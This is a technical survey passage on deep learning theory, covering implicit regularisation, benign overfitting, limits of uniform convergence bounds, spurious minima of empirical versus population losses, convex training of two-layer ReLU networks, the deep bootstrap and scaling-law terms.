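Gradient descent can produce weights with a small norm even when the loss has no norm penalty. In linear regression, each gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of them throughout training. Any two exact fits differ by a vector orthogonal to every input. The fit that gradient descent reaches has no component orthogonal to the inputs, so it has the smallest norm of all exact fits. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a form of implicit regularisation, but note that it doesn't explain why some architectures perform better than others.

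For classification with exponential-type losses, the weights of a linear network grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin. *Theory IIIb* (2018) argues that this result extends to deep networks and resolves the puzzle. Such a general claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where changing only the starting point changed the result by 29 points. Non-linear margin problems can also have stationary points that are not optimal, as in the one-dimensional example of Drabik and colleagues, so even convergence to a stationary point would not guarantee the largest margin.

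Other bounds take the starting weights into account. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019) bounds the expected classification error of deep ReLU networks trained from random initialisation. This bound applies to the networks that training finds, so bad global minima elsewhere do not contradict it.

### When fitting the noise is harmless

Fitting the data with a small norm is not always possible. If a constant share of the labels is pure noise, fitting every label takes a total weight that grows like $\sqrt n$, so the norm bound stops shrinking as $n$ grows. The population risk can still approach its optimum. Bartlett and colleagues found conditions for this "benign overfitting" in linear regression, and Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) restate them in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*.

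The predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy label. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and define two effective ranks,

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ with $r_k\ge bn$, for a certain constant $b$. The overfitting is benign if

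$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0 .$$

Together these conditions guarantee that the risk approaches the noise level $\sigma^2$, and the last two are also necessary.

Suppose one direction has variance 1 and carries all the signal, while $D$ other directions each have variance $1/D$. With $n=100$ and $D=10{,}000$, the weak parts of different training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the predictor can use them to fit each example's noise separately. A new input overlaps little with any of these weak parts. For squared error without the factor $\frac12$, the noise fitted in the weak directions therefore adds about $\sigma^2n/D=0.01\sigma^2$ to the population risk. Noise in the signal direction adds about $\sigma^2/n$, which is also $0.01\sigma^2$. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty that shrinks the signal by about 1%. These three effects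 correspond, in order, to the third, second and first conditions.

If all $D$ directions have variance 1 instead, the conditions conflict because the first requires $D$ to be much smaller than $n$ and the third requires it to be much larger. When $D$ is much larger than $n$, the noise is still harmless, but the predictor loses most of the signal.

The noisy two-point problem is the opposite case. With one label per input and a vanishing penalty, the network fits both labels, and its expected population risk is $2\sigma^2$, twice the optimum. New examples always fall on one of the two training inputs, so every prediction includes the full noise in the label fitted there.

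### The objection to uniform bounds

In benign overfitting, the training risk is zero and the population risk is close to $\sigma^2$, so the difference between them stays close to $\sigma^2$ even as the excess risk shrinks. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) raises a more serious problem, which appears even without label noise.

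In one experiment, five-layer networks of width 1,024 were trained on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Two established norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the norms in them grew with $n$. Doubling the data cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by at least 60%. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with $n$.

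Better norms would not solve the problem in general. Nagarajan and Kolter construct examples in which the classifiers that gradient descent produces all have test error below some small $\epsilon$. Even if the class contains only these classifiers, a two-sided uniform bound exceeds $1-\epsilon$, so it is almost trivial.

A linear classifier illustrates the argument. Each input consists of its label $y=\pm1$ and a Gaussian vector $z$ with $D=100n$ coordinates and typical squared length $2n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. One gradient step from zero on the logistic loss gives weights proportional to $\sum_iy_ix_i$. On a new example, the label coordinate contributes $n$ to the margin, and the $z$ coordinates contribute noise with standard deviation $0.2n$. The classifier therefore misclassifies fewer than one new example in a million.

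Reversing every $z_i$ in the training sample changes the contribution of $z_i$ from about $+2n$ to $-2n$. The margin falls to about $-n$, and the classifier gets almost every reversed example wrong. The reversed sample was just as likely as the original, so whichever sample we draw, the class contains a classifier, trained on its reversal, that fails on our sample and works almost perfectly on the population. The largest difference between empirical and population risk is therefore close to 1. Excluding classifiers with high population risk does not reduce it, because every classifier in the class already has low population risk.

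### Replies

Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor, and apply it to a surrogate $h'$ that behaves similarly. For a learned predictor $h$, they split

$$F(h)-F_n(h)=[F(h)-F(h')]+[F(h')-F_n(h')]+[F_n(h')-F_n(h)] .$$

Only the middle term needs a uniform bound. In overparameterised regression, the surrogate is the minimum-norm exact fit to the same inputs with noiseless labels. Its residuals on the real sample are exactly the label noise, so under the benign conditions its training and population risks are both close to $\sigma^2$. The first term is small, and the last is about $\sigma^2$ because $h$ has fitted the noise.

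They also prove that no class containing $h$ with probability above $2/3$ has an expected largest difference that settles at or below $1.5\sigma^2$. This is again because a predictor fitted to the same inputs with reversed noise has an average squared error of about $4\sigma^2$ on the original labels, although its population risk is close to $\sigma^2$.

For the linear classifier, we can build a surrogate by keeping the labels and retraining with freshly drawn vectors $z_i$. The new classifier doesn't depend on the original vectors, so the original sample is effectively new data, and the classifier labels it almost perfectly. Negrea and colleagues use this kind of partial redrawing for a related example. Uniform convergence is still not a complete explanation, because we have to show separately that $h$ and its surrogate have similar population risks. The noiseless surrogate can also be built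 only in theory, because it requires knowing the true function.

The other reply is to change the training problem. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their results do not rule out useful uniform bounds for gradient descent with weight decay. For two-layer networks and a fixed penalty per example, the norm limit gives a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, although it may take millions of examples to become informative. They exclude this case because the puzzle is why networks perform well without a penalty, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* still poses that puzzle in 2026.

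## Whether empirical and population losses share their stationary points

Uniform convergence makes the empirical loss close in value to the population loss. But gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes.

### Close values, different minima

Take a population loss with a single weight, $F(t)=\frac12t^2$, and suppose that sampling adds a small ripple:

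$$F_n(t)=\frac12t^2+0.01\sin(100t).$$

This example uses a regular ripple instead of random sampling error so that the minima are easy to count. The two functions never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the ripple, $\cos(100t)$, cancels the slope of the parabola many times between $t=-1$ and $t=1$. $F$ therefore has one stationary point, while $F_n$ has 63, of which 32 are local minima. The highest local minimum, near $t=0.976$, is 0.474, and the global minimum is about $-0.01$. An error of 0.01 in the function values can thus leave gradient descent 0.48 above the optimum.

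The extra minima are all shallow. $F$ only falls on the way from any of them to $t=0$, so $F_n$ can rise by at most 0.02. More generally, if the two losses differ by at most $\nu$ everywhere, then $F_n$ rises by at most $2\nu$ along any path on which $F$ never rises.

If $F_n$ is close enough to $F$ in value, it has a local minimum near a strict local minimum of $F$. The certificate for the six-neuron student showed that $F$ is higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre. If the difference is more than $2\nu$, the same holds for $F_n$. Every sufficiently large sample therefore gives $F_n$ a local minimum inside the sphere, even though a copy of the teacher has zero loss on the same data. More data might remove the minima that sampling adds, but not those of the population loss.

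### When gradients and curvatures also converge

Mei and colleagues give conditions under which a large sample adds no stationary points at all. Let the loss have $p$ weights, confined to a ball. With high probability, once $n\ge Cp\log p$, everywhere in the ball

$$\|\nabla F_n-\nabla F\|\le\tau\sqrt{\frac{Cp\log n}{n}},\qquad \|\nabla^2F_n-\nabla^2F\|\le\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{Cp\log n}{n}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. The result has three assumptions. The gradient of the loss on one example must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, its curvature in any direction must have at most exponential tails, and its Hessian must change at a bounded rate as the weights move.

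To compare stationary points, the population loss must also be "strongly Morse". This means that its gradient is longer than some $\varepsilon>0$ on the edge of the ball, and that wherever inside the ball the gradient is no longer than $\varepsilon$, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least $\eta>0$ in absolute value. If

$$n\ \ge\ 4Cp\log n\cdot\max\Bigl(\frac{\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2},\frac{\tau^4}{\eta^2}\Bigr),$$

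then the stationary points of the two losses correspond one to one, and each pair has the same number of negative eigenvalues. Minima correspond to minima and saddles to saddles. For a somewhat larger sample, the distance between partners is at most $\frac{2\tau}{\eta}\sqrt{Cp\log n/n}$.

We can show this by deforming $F$ gradually into $F_n$ through the mixtures $(1-s)F+sF_n$. At this sample size the gradients differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and the Hessians by at most $\eta/2$. Any stationary point of a mixture therefore lies where the population gradient is small, and the mixture's Hessian has no eigenvalue within $\eta/2$ of zero there. Stationary points can appear or vanish only if an eigenvalue passes through zero or a point crosses the edge of the ball, and neither can happen. In the ripple example $\eta=1$, so the argument requires the curvatures to differ by at most $\frac12$,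 but they differ by as much as 100.

Mei and colleagues apply the theorem to a single sigmoid neuron fit to 0/1 labels with the squared loss, which is non-convex in the weights. If the labels come from a neuron of the same kind, the empirical loss has a unique local minimum in the ball once $n\ge Cd\log d$. Gradient descent started in a suitable region converges to this minimum exponentially fast, at a rate that does not depend on $d$ or $n$. A finite number of symmetric minima causes no difficulty. For a mixture of two Gaussians, the empirical loss has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the components.

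Such results can also hold when there are more weights than examples. If only $s_0$ entries of the true weight vector are non-zero and the objective includes an $\ell_1$ penalty, the sigmoid neuron's objective has a unique local minimum with a sample size proportional to $s_0$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires sparsity and a loss that depends on the weights only through a single linear function.

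### What fails for ReLU networks

Over-parameterised ReLU networks violate most of the conditions of the one-to-one theorem:

| Condition | ReLU networks with more weights than examples |
|---|---|
| $n$ exceeds $p\log p$, up to constants | Fails by definition. The 512-unit network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 has about 1.2 million weights for 50,000 images. |
| Gradients with light tails | Fails for the squared loss with Gaussian inputs, because the gradient multiplies the error by the input. Bounded inputs avoid this. |
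| A Hessian that changes at a bounded rate | Fails, because the gradient on one example jumps where a neuron switches on or off. |
| No zero eigenvalues at stationary points | Fails wherever it is possible to rescale neurons or shift weight between parallel ones at no cost. |
| A gradient bounded away from zero on the edge of the ball | Holds for a large enough ball with weight decay. Without it, the loss can keep falling as the weights grow. |

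The jumps in the gradient cause a problem even for one neuron with unlimited data. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the teacher is a neuron with weight vector $v$ of length 1, and the student is a neuron with weight vector $w$ and outer weight 1. As long as no input in the sample crosses the student's activation boundary, the student's outputs are linear in $w$, so the squared loss is convex. For any sample, the Hessian of the empirical loss therefore has no negative eigenvalues wherever it exists.

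The population loss does curve downwards in places. If the angle between $w$ and $v$ is $\varphi$, the closed form for Gaussian inputs gives a curvature of

$$\frac12-\frac{\sin\varphi}{\pi\|w\|}$$

in the direction that turns $w$ towards $v$. For a student of length $\frac12$ at right angles to the teacher, this is about $-0.14$. The empirical curvature in the same direction tends to $+0.5$. The difference of 0.64 does not shrink as $n$ grows, because it comes from the kinks, which the Hessian ignores. Each kink changes the slope by an amount of order $1/n$, but a turn of fixed size crosses a number of kinks proportional to $n$.

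The same convexity holds for any number of student neurons with fixed outer weights. If the population loss has a strict saddle, any stationary point of the empirical loss near it must be a local minimum or lie on a kink. It cannot be an ordinary saddle with a negative Hessian eigenvalue, so the correspondence of Mei and colleagues cannot carry over unchanged.

Stationary points can still match when the conditions fail. In the two-point problem with noisy labels, the kinks are at $w=0$ for every sample, and the empirical objective only replaces the true label at each input with the sample mean. If both means exceed $\beta$, the empirical objective has the same kinds of stationary point as the population objective, including the arcs of flat minima that the theorem excludes. If a mean falls below $\beta$, the stationary points that use that input disappear.

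### Population losses with flat directions

Some conditions on the Hessian are stricter than necessary. Li, Tang and Wakin (2019), in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*, require only that the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian be at least $\eta$ away from zero wherever the population gradient is small. A saddle can then have flat directions if it also has a direction of clearly negative curvature. If the gradients and Hessians of the two losses are close enough, their local minima still correspond one to one. Any saddles of the empirical loss near a population saddle are also strict, but the two losses can have different numbers of saddles.

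Their example is phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector $x^*$ from measurements $(a_i\cdot x^*)^2$ with known random vectors $a_i$. Squaring removes the sign, so $x^*$ and $-x^*$ fit the measurements equally well. If $x^*$ has length 1 and the loss is the squared error of the measurements, the population loss has a sphere of saddles of radius $1/\sqrt3$ in the subspace perpendicular to $x^*$. The curvature is zero along the sphere and $-4$ towards $x^*$, so the strongly Morse condition fails but the weaker one holds. In two-dimensional simulations of a related matrix problem, Li and colleagues still found extra saddles with 1,000 measurements. Their proof for phase retrieval needs on the order of $d^2$ measurements, up to logarithmic factors, which they attribute to their method rather than the problem.

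Flat minima violate even the weaker condition, because the smallest eigenvalue of their Hessian is zero. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for matrix factorisation by treating all equivalent factorisations of a matrix as a single point. We can handle the rescaling of a ReLU neuron in the same way, by describing the neuron by the direction of its input weights and the product of their norm and its output weight. Split neurons are harder to handle because the dimension of the set of equivalent weights depends on how many neurons are parallel or zero. Li and colleagues exclude rank-deficient matrices for a similar reason.

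### Smoothing away the shallow minima

If only the values of the two losses are close, changing the algorithm can make up for the missing information about slopes. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, run gradient descent on a smoothed version of the empirical loss,

$$\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[F_n(\theta+z)\bigr],$$

where $z$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. They estimate its gradient from values of $F_n$ at random nearby points, so $F_n$ itself can have kinks. They also add small random steps to escape from saddles.

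In the ripple example, smoothing with $\sigma=0.05$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004, and raises the parabola by a constant. The result is convex, and its only minimum is almost exactly at zero.

The right amount of smoothing depends on the dimension. Suppose the two losses differ by at most $\nu$, and the Hessian of the population loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit distance. After smoothing, the sampling error can still change the curvature by order $\nu/\sigma^2$, while the smoothing itself distorts it by order $\rho\sqrt d\,\sigma$. Jin and colleagues choose $\sigma=\sqrt{\varepsilon/(\rho d)}$, and prove that if

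$$\nu\ \le\ c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{3/2}}{\sqrt\rho\,d}$$

for a small enough constant $c$, the method finds a point where the population gradient is shorter than $\varepsilon$ and no eigenvalue of the population Hessian is below $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$. The number of evaluations of $F_n$ is polynomial.

No method that evaluates $F_n$ a polynomial number of times can tolerate a much larger error in general, because there are losses on which every such method fails once $\nu$ exceeds this limit by a logarithmic factor. With exponentially many evaluations, a grid search can tolerate an error larger by a factor of $d$. Beyond that, the values of $F_n$ do not contain enough information for any method to succeed.

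For a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, the guarantee requires on the order of $d^4/\varepsilon^3$ examples, up to logarithms, to recover the teacher to within $\varepsilon$. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is ten million examples, ignoring constants, which is a lot for ten unknown weights. The guarantee also concerns minima of the population loss, so the method could still end at the six-neuron minimum.

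### Sharp minima that more data does not remove

Kinks can create spurious minima that persist however large the sample becomes. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, prove this for phase retrieval with an absolute-value loss:

$$F_n(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl|(a_i\cdot x)^2-(a_i\cdot x^*)^2\Bigr| .$$

This version is called robust because outliers affect it less than they affect the squared loss. For Gaussian $a_i$ and $x^*$ of length 1, the only minima of the population loss are $\pm x^*$. Its other stationary points are zero and the vectors of length about 0.44 orthogonal to $x^*$, all of which are strict saddles.

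Nevertheless, for every fixed dimension $d\ge4$, the probability that $F_n$ has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as $n$ tends to infinity. These minima are sharp, meaning the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from them.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ be independent standard Gaussian numbers with average $\bar\alpha$, and let

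$$H_n(t)=-t^2+\bar\alpha\,|t| .$$

The population loss is $-t^2$, which has a maximum at zero. The empirical loss adds $\bar\alpha|t|$, where the average $\bar\alpha$ is typically of size $1/\sqrt n$ and is positive with probability $\frac12$ for every $n$. When $\bar\alpha$ is positive, $\bar\alpha|t|$ is larger than $t^2$ near zero, so zero becomes a sharp local minimum. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\bar\alpha=0.01$, the barrier on each side is 0.005 away and 0.000025 high. More data typically makes this minimum narrower and shallower, but no less likely to occur.

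Away from zero, the slopes of $H_n$ and the population loss differ by at most $|\bar\alpha|$, and their curvatures are equal. All the quantities compared in the smooth theory converge, and the minimum comes entirely from the kink at zero.

In phase retrieval, each example has a kink wherever $x$ fits its measurement exactly. A sharp minimum can form where the kinks of $d$ examples meet. Wang and colleagues count such points in a thin tube around the sphere of saddles, whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$:

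- There are on the order of $n^d$ ways to choose $d$ examples.
- The point that a choice determines lies in the tube with probability of order $1/n$.
- The slopes of the remaining examples must then nearly cancel in all $d$ directions, which has probability of order $n^{-d/2}$.

The expected number of spurious minima therefore grows at least like $n^{d/2-1}$. A few samples with enormous numbers of minima could account for this whole average, even if a typical sample had none. Wang and colleagues rule this out by also calculating the average of the squared count, which bounds how unevenly the minima can be spread over samples. They had suspected the result since an attempt in 2021 to prove the opposite. The idea of counting in a thin tube came from ChatGPT in 2026.

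With $d=4$ and 100 random problems at each of several sample sizes from 12 to 64, more than half of the problems had a sharp spurious minimum. Gradient methods rarely seem to get trapped, though. In 100 dimensions, Wang and colleagues started a randomly perturbed method close to the sphere of saddles, and it usually recovered $\pm x^*$ once there were more than about four measurements per dimension. Their theorem holds the dimension fixed as $n$ grows, so it can't be used to predict how many spurious minima there are at that ratio.

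The theorem does not yet cover ReLU networks with squared loss. The kinks of the absolute-value loss always bend upwards, which can hold a minimum in place. A ReLU kink occurs where a neuron switches on or off, and its direction depends on the residual. With a positive outer weight, the kink bends upwards if the output there is too high and downwards if it is too low. Wang and colleagues' definitions exclude losses with downward kinks, and the counting argument would have to include several neurons at once.

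The nearest case is a single neuron with activation $|z|$ and squared loss, which is another form of phase retrieval. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by McRae that modestly enlarging the set of unknowns makes this problem's empirical landscape benign. McRae left open whether the problem has spurious minima without this enlargement.

### Counting minima when dimension and sample grow together

The theorem of Mei and colleagues needs more than $p\log p$ examples, and Wang and colleagues fix the dimension. Newer work lets $n$ and $d$ grow together with the ratio $\alpha=n/d$ fixed, and counts the minima directly with the Kac–Rice formula. For a smooth random loss, the formula gives the expected number of stationary points as

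$$\int p_\theta(0)\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\det\nabla^2F_n(\theta)\bigr|\ \Big|\ \nabla F_n(\theta)=0\Bigr]\,d\theta ,$$

where $p_\theta(0)$ is the probability density of a zero gradient at $\theta$. In one dimension, a slope that crosses zero steeply spends little time near zero, and the factor $|F_n''|$ compensates so that each crossing counts once. Counting only the points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue gives the local minima.

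The probability that a region contains a minimum is at most the expected number of minima in it. If that expected number shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, the region almost certainly contains no minima when $d$ is large. A large expected number does not show that the region usually contains a minimum, because a few rare samples with very many minima may account for most of the expectation.

Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, derive an upper bound on the exponential growth rate of the expected number of local minima for Gaussian inputs. Their setting includes two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons, but they evaluate the bound fully only for convex losses, which have at most one minimum. The bound is tight in that case, which is a meaningful check because an upper bound on an average could easily have allowed many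 minima.

For losses that depend on one linear function of the inputs, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, evaluate the bound without convexity. If the population loss has a unique minimiser, their condition typically holds once $\alpha$ exceeds a constant, which removes the factor $\log d$ from the earlier requirement. The conclusion is slightly weaker because there might still be more than one local minimum, though all of them have asymptotically the same training loss and the same distance from the true weights. Montanari and Saeed expect the minimum to be unique.

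They tested this on regression with Tukey's loss, which is flat for large errors so outliers have no influence. In 200 dimensions, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each of 30 data sets. Above a critical ratio, all the runs on a data set ended at the same point, and below it they ended far apart. The critical ratio in the simulations is lower than the one they can prove, and they conjecture its exact value.

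*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) counts the minima of phase retrieval with a smooth loss. The spurious minima disappear above a finite $\alpha$, according to calculations at the level of rigour usual in physics. The smooth and absolute-value losses therefore behave differently in the same recovery problem, although the comparison is loose because the dimension grows in one result and stays fixed in the other.

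As $\alpha$ increases, gradient descent starts to succeed before the predicted minima disappear. Maillard and colleagues calculated the $\alpha$ at which the Hessian at a typical predicted minimum acquires a negative eigenvalue in the direction of the signal. At this value, their upper bound on the number of minima is still exponentially large. In simulations with 512 dimensions and starting points unrelated to the signal, the success rate of gradient descent rose close to this value. The disappearance of every spurious minimum is therefore sufficient for training to succeed, but apparently not necessary.

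None of these counts applies to the over-parameterised networks used in practice. The counts require losses with several continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU, and a number of neurons that stays fixed as the data grow.

### Minima that are lowest within a fixed distance

Zimmermann and colleagues obtain a result for ReLU networks with a different restriction. They consider only minima that are the lowest points within a fixed distance $r$ of themselves. In the ripple example, neighbouring minima are about 0.06 apart and each spurious one has a lower neighbour, so only the global minimum qualifies when $r=0.07$. The sharp minimum of $-t^2+\bar\alpha|t|$ stops qualifying when $\bar\alpha<r$.

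The setting is the same as in their population theorem for students with a learned skip connection, and the labels are noiseless. For every $r>0$, if the training inputs resemble a Gaussian sample closely enough for that $r$, every minimum of this restricted kind with non-negative outer weights has zero empirical loss. A large enough sample of independent Gaussian inputs meets this condition with high probability.

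The proof uses only the convergence of the loss values, so kinks in the loss do not affect it. Suppose the theorem were false for some $r$. Then there would be a sequence of increasingly accurate data sets, each with a minimum of this kind whose loss is positive. Zimmermann and colleagues show that these minima stay in a bounded region, so a subsequence converges. Because each minimum is the lowest point within distance $r$ and the loss values converge, the limit is a local minimum of the population loss. By the population theorem, the limit fits the teacher exactly, so its loss is zero on every data set. But the minima in the subsequence eventually come within $r$ of the limit, so their loss can be no higher than zero, which contradicts the assumption that it is positive.

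The proof is by contradiction, so it does not give the number of examples needed for a given $r$. It also does not cover narrow minima, which gradient descent with small steps could still reach. Zimmermann and colleagues say it remains open whether ordinary spurious minima of the empirical loss disappear as well.

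## How large the gaps are in trained networks

For two-layer ReLU networks on small data sets, researchers can measure the optimisation gap by solving the convex program to find the optimum. For larger networks, they measure related quantities instead, such as how much worse a network does when it is trained repeatedly on the same examples rather than on fresh ones.

### Small problems with a computable optimum

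Pilanci and Ergen trained networks of widths 8, 15 and 50 on five points on a line, with inputs $-2,-1,0,1,2$ and labels $1,-1,1,1,-1$, using ten random starts for each width. Wider networks reached the optimum more often. Since $m^*\le n+1=6$, the relaxation gap is zero at all three widths, so any run that stopped above the convex optimum has a true optimisation gap.

The size of the gap is less clear. Pilanci and Ergen report a final objective of 0.001 for both gradient descent and the convex program, while Ergen and Pilanci give the penalty constant for this test as $\beta=0.001$. These figures are inconsistent, because the vector $v=0.001\,(1,-3,2,1,-1)$ satisfies the dual constraint, so the optimum at that $\beta$ is at least 0.0079.

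In a test with 50 points in the plane, 50 neurons and the hinge loss, gradient descent ended at an objective of 0.0032, about a quarter above the full convex program's optimum of 0.0026. A sampled program with 50 random patterns reached 0.0028 in 1.5 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for the full program and 890 for gradient descent. When Pilanci and Ergen placed one negative point close to the positive ones, all ten runs of gradient descent got stuck at an objective much higher than the convex program's optimum.

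Other networks have almost no gap. A two-layer linear convolutional network trained on 387 images from CIFAR-10 reached an objective value of 0.804, compared with a convex optimum of 0.803. All five runs produced nearly the same filters.

*Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) makes the broadest comparison, covering 438 training problems built from 73 small data sets and six penalty strengths. It counts a problem as solved if the objective is at most twice the lowest value that any method found. A convex solver solved 25% more problems than the best competing method, even though gradient descent and Adam were each tried with seven step sizes and three random seeds. Ordinary training therefore often stayed at more than twice a value known to be reachable. The true gap may be larger, because the convex solver used only a sample of the possible activation patterns.

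The same work includes a test with Gaussian inputs and labels from a 100-neuron teacher network. Four of ten runs of gradient descent ended at suboptimal stationary points, while every run of the convex solver classified all training examples correctly. The convex program included every activation pattern that occurred during gradient descent, so it could represent every network that gradient descent visited.

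### Lower training objective, mixed test accuracy

Pilanci and Ergen also trained 12-neuron networks to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using 106 training examples with 100 features each. They compared gradient descent with three sampled convex programs:

| Method | Training objective | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0042 | 62.75% |
| Convex, patterns of the trained network | 0.0022 | 66.80% |
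| Convex, patterns of the initial network | 0.0032 | 60.15% |
| Convex, initial patterns plus altered copies | 0.0032 | 60.20% |

(The conference paper describes the first two sets of patterns in the opposite order. The table follows another version, in which Pilanci and Ergen assign the initial patterns to the second program.)

All three programs reached a lower objective than gradient descent, but only one had better test accuracy. A stationary network already solves the sampled program for its own patterns. If the labels in the table are right, that program's lower objective means that gradient descent had not yet reached a stationary point, and part of its gap came from stopping too early.

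Test accuracies on 20 of the small data sets in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* are just as mixed. For ReLU networks with tuned penalties, Adam was more accurate than the convex program on nine data sets, less accurate on seven and equal on four. The convex program's main advantage was reliability. On a data set of fetal heart recordings, Adam reached 36.5% accuracy, while the convex program reached 89.9%.

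On full-size image data sets, Ergen and Pilanci report higher accuracy for the convex approach throughout:

| Two-layer network | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2% | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| Convex | 56.9% | 90.6% | 26.8% |
| Clustered features, ordinary training | 77.7% | 92.6% | 47.7% |
| Clustered features, convex | 81.6% | 93.3% | 53.9% |

These differences do not measure the optimisation gap under weight decay. Ergen and Pilanci changed the penalty so that the problem splits into one convex program per class, sampled only as many patterns as there were neurons, and solved the programs with stochastic gradient methods. Patterns from random convolutional filters did substantially better than patterns from Gaussian vectors, so at least one of the two programs did not reach the optimum of the full program. On CIFAR-10, preprocessing the images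 with a clustering algorithm added about 24 percentage points, whereas the convex approach added three or four.

A few experiments extend the comparison to deeper networks. In *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, the convex form of a three-layer parallel network was at least as accurate as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. *Path Regularization* (2021) stacks such networks, training each by convex optimisation on top of the previous ones. The fifth stage reached almost 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 60% for a single stage. Each stage is a convex problem once the earlier stages are fixed, but nothing guarantees that the stack as a whole is optimal.

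### Training on reused and on fresh data

For deep networks, we can compute neither the empirical optimum nor the population optimum, so the sampling gap is out of reach. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured something related by training each network twice. One run takes repeated passes over a fixed training set. The other uses the same architecture, optimiser and number of steps, but draws new examples at every step, so it follows the population loss. They then write

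$$\text{test error}_{\text{reused}}=\text{test error}_{\text{fresh}}+\text{bootstrap error}.$$

The bootstrap error is the difference between the population risks of two trained networks. It is also the difference between their excess risks, because the unknown population optimum cancels. The sampling gap is a difference between two optimal values.

The experiment needs far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, because matching a hundred passes over 50,000 images without reusing any takes five million. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore generated six million similar images with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They stopped both runs when the network trained on reused images reached 1% training error. They mainly measured soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional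 architectures, the soft-errors of the two runs were often within 3% of each other, even though one run had seen 100 times as many different images.

A second test used real photographs of dogs and birds from ImageNet. The run that reused data made 120 passes over 10,000 images, and the other made fewer than eight passes over 155,000. The second run only approximates training on fresh data because it also repeated images, though random cropping and flipping made the repeats differ. The two runs again had close test errors.

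Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well from finite data largely because they learn quickly from unlimited data. For example, they compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both fitted the 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster from unlimited data, and each network's test error was nearly the same whether it trained on the 50,000 images or on unlimited data.

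The stopping rule limits what this implies about the value of more data. Once the reused run has fitted its training set, it barely changes, while the fresh run keeps improving. The bootstrap error at the stopping time can therefore be small even when the excess population risk is large.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of the labels are randomly wrong, in both the training and the test data. A network that learns the true probabilities from fresh data predicts the likelier label, so its test error is 10%. A network that fits every noisy training label may behave more like a random draw from the label distribution, which would give a test error of $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$. Yet both have a soft-error of 18%, because the first network gives only 90% probability to its prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft-error partly because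 they wanted a difference that could vanish as data and models grow. In their experiments, the test losses of the fresh-data and reused-data runs diverged drastically, even where the soft-errors stayed close. This happens because the weights keep growing when data is reused, which makes the network overconfident.

They also found larger bootstrap errors for small samples and for training without random cropping and flipping. In linear regression with 1,000 dimensions and 20 examples, training on fresh data gave a much lower error than reusing the same examples.

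*Generalizing similarity in noisy setups* (2022) reports a later test with pairs of images from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST. With 10% label noise, test error rose in both kinds of run, but more with reused data, as we would expect from the noisy two-point problem.

### What the terms of a scaling law mean

Researchers do not know the lowest possible training objective of any large language model. What they have are scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known form, called Chinchilla after the model it accompanied, predicts the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

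$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}} .$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token of unseen text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the three terms as irreducible entropy, error from finite model size and error from finite data.

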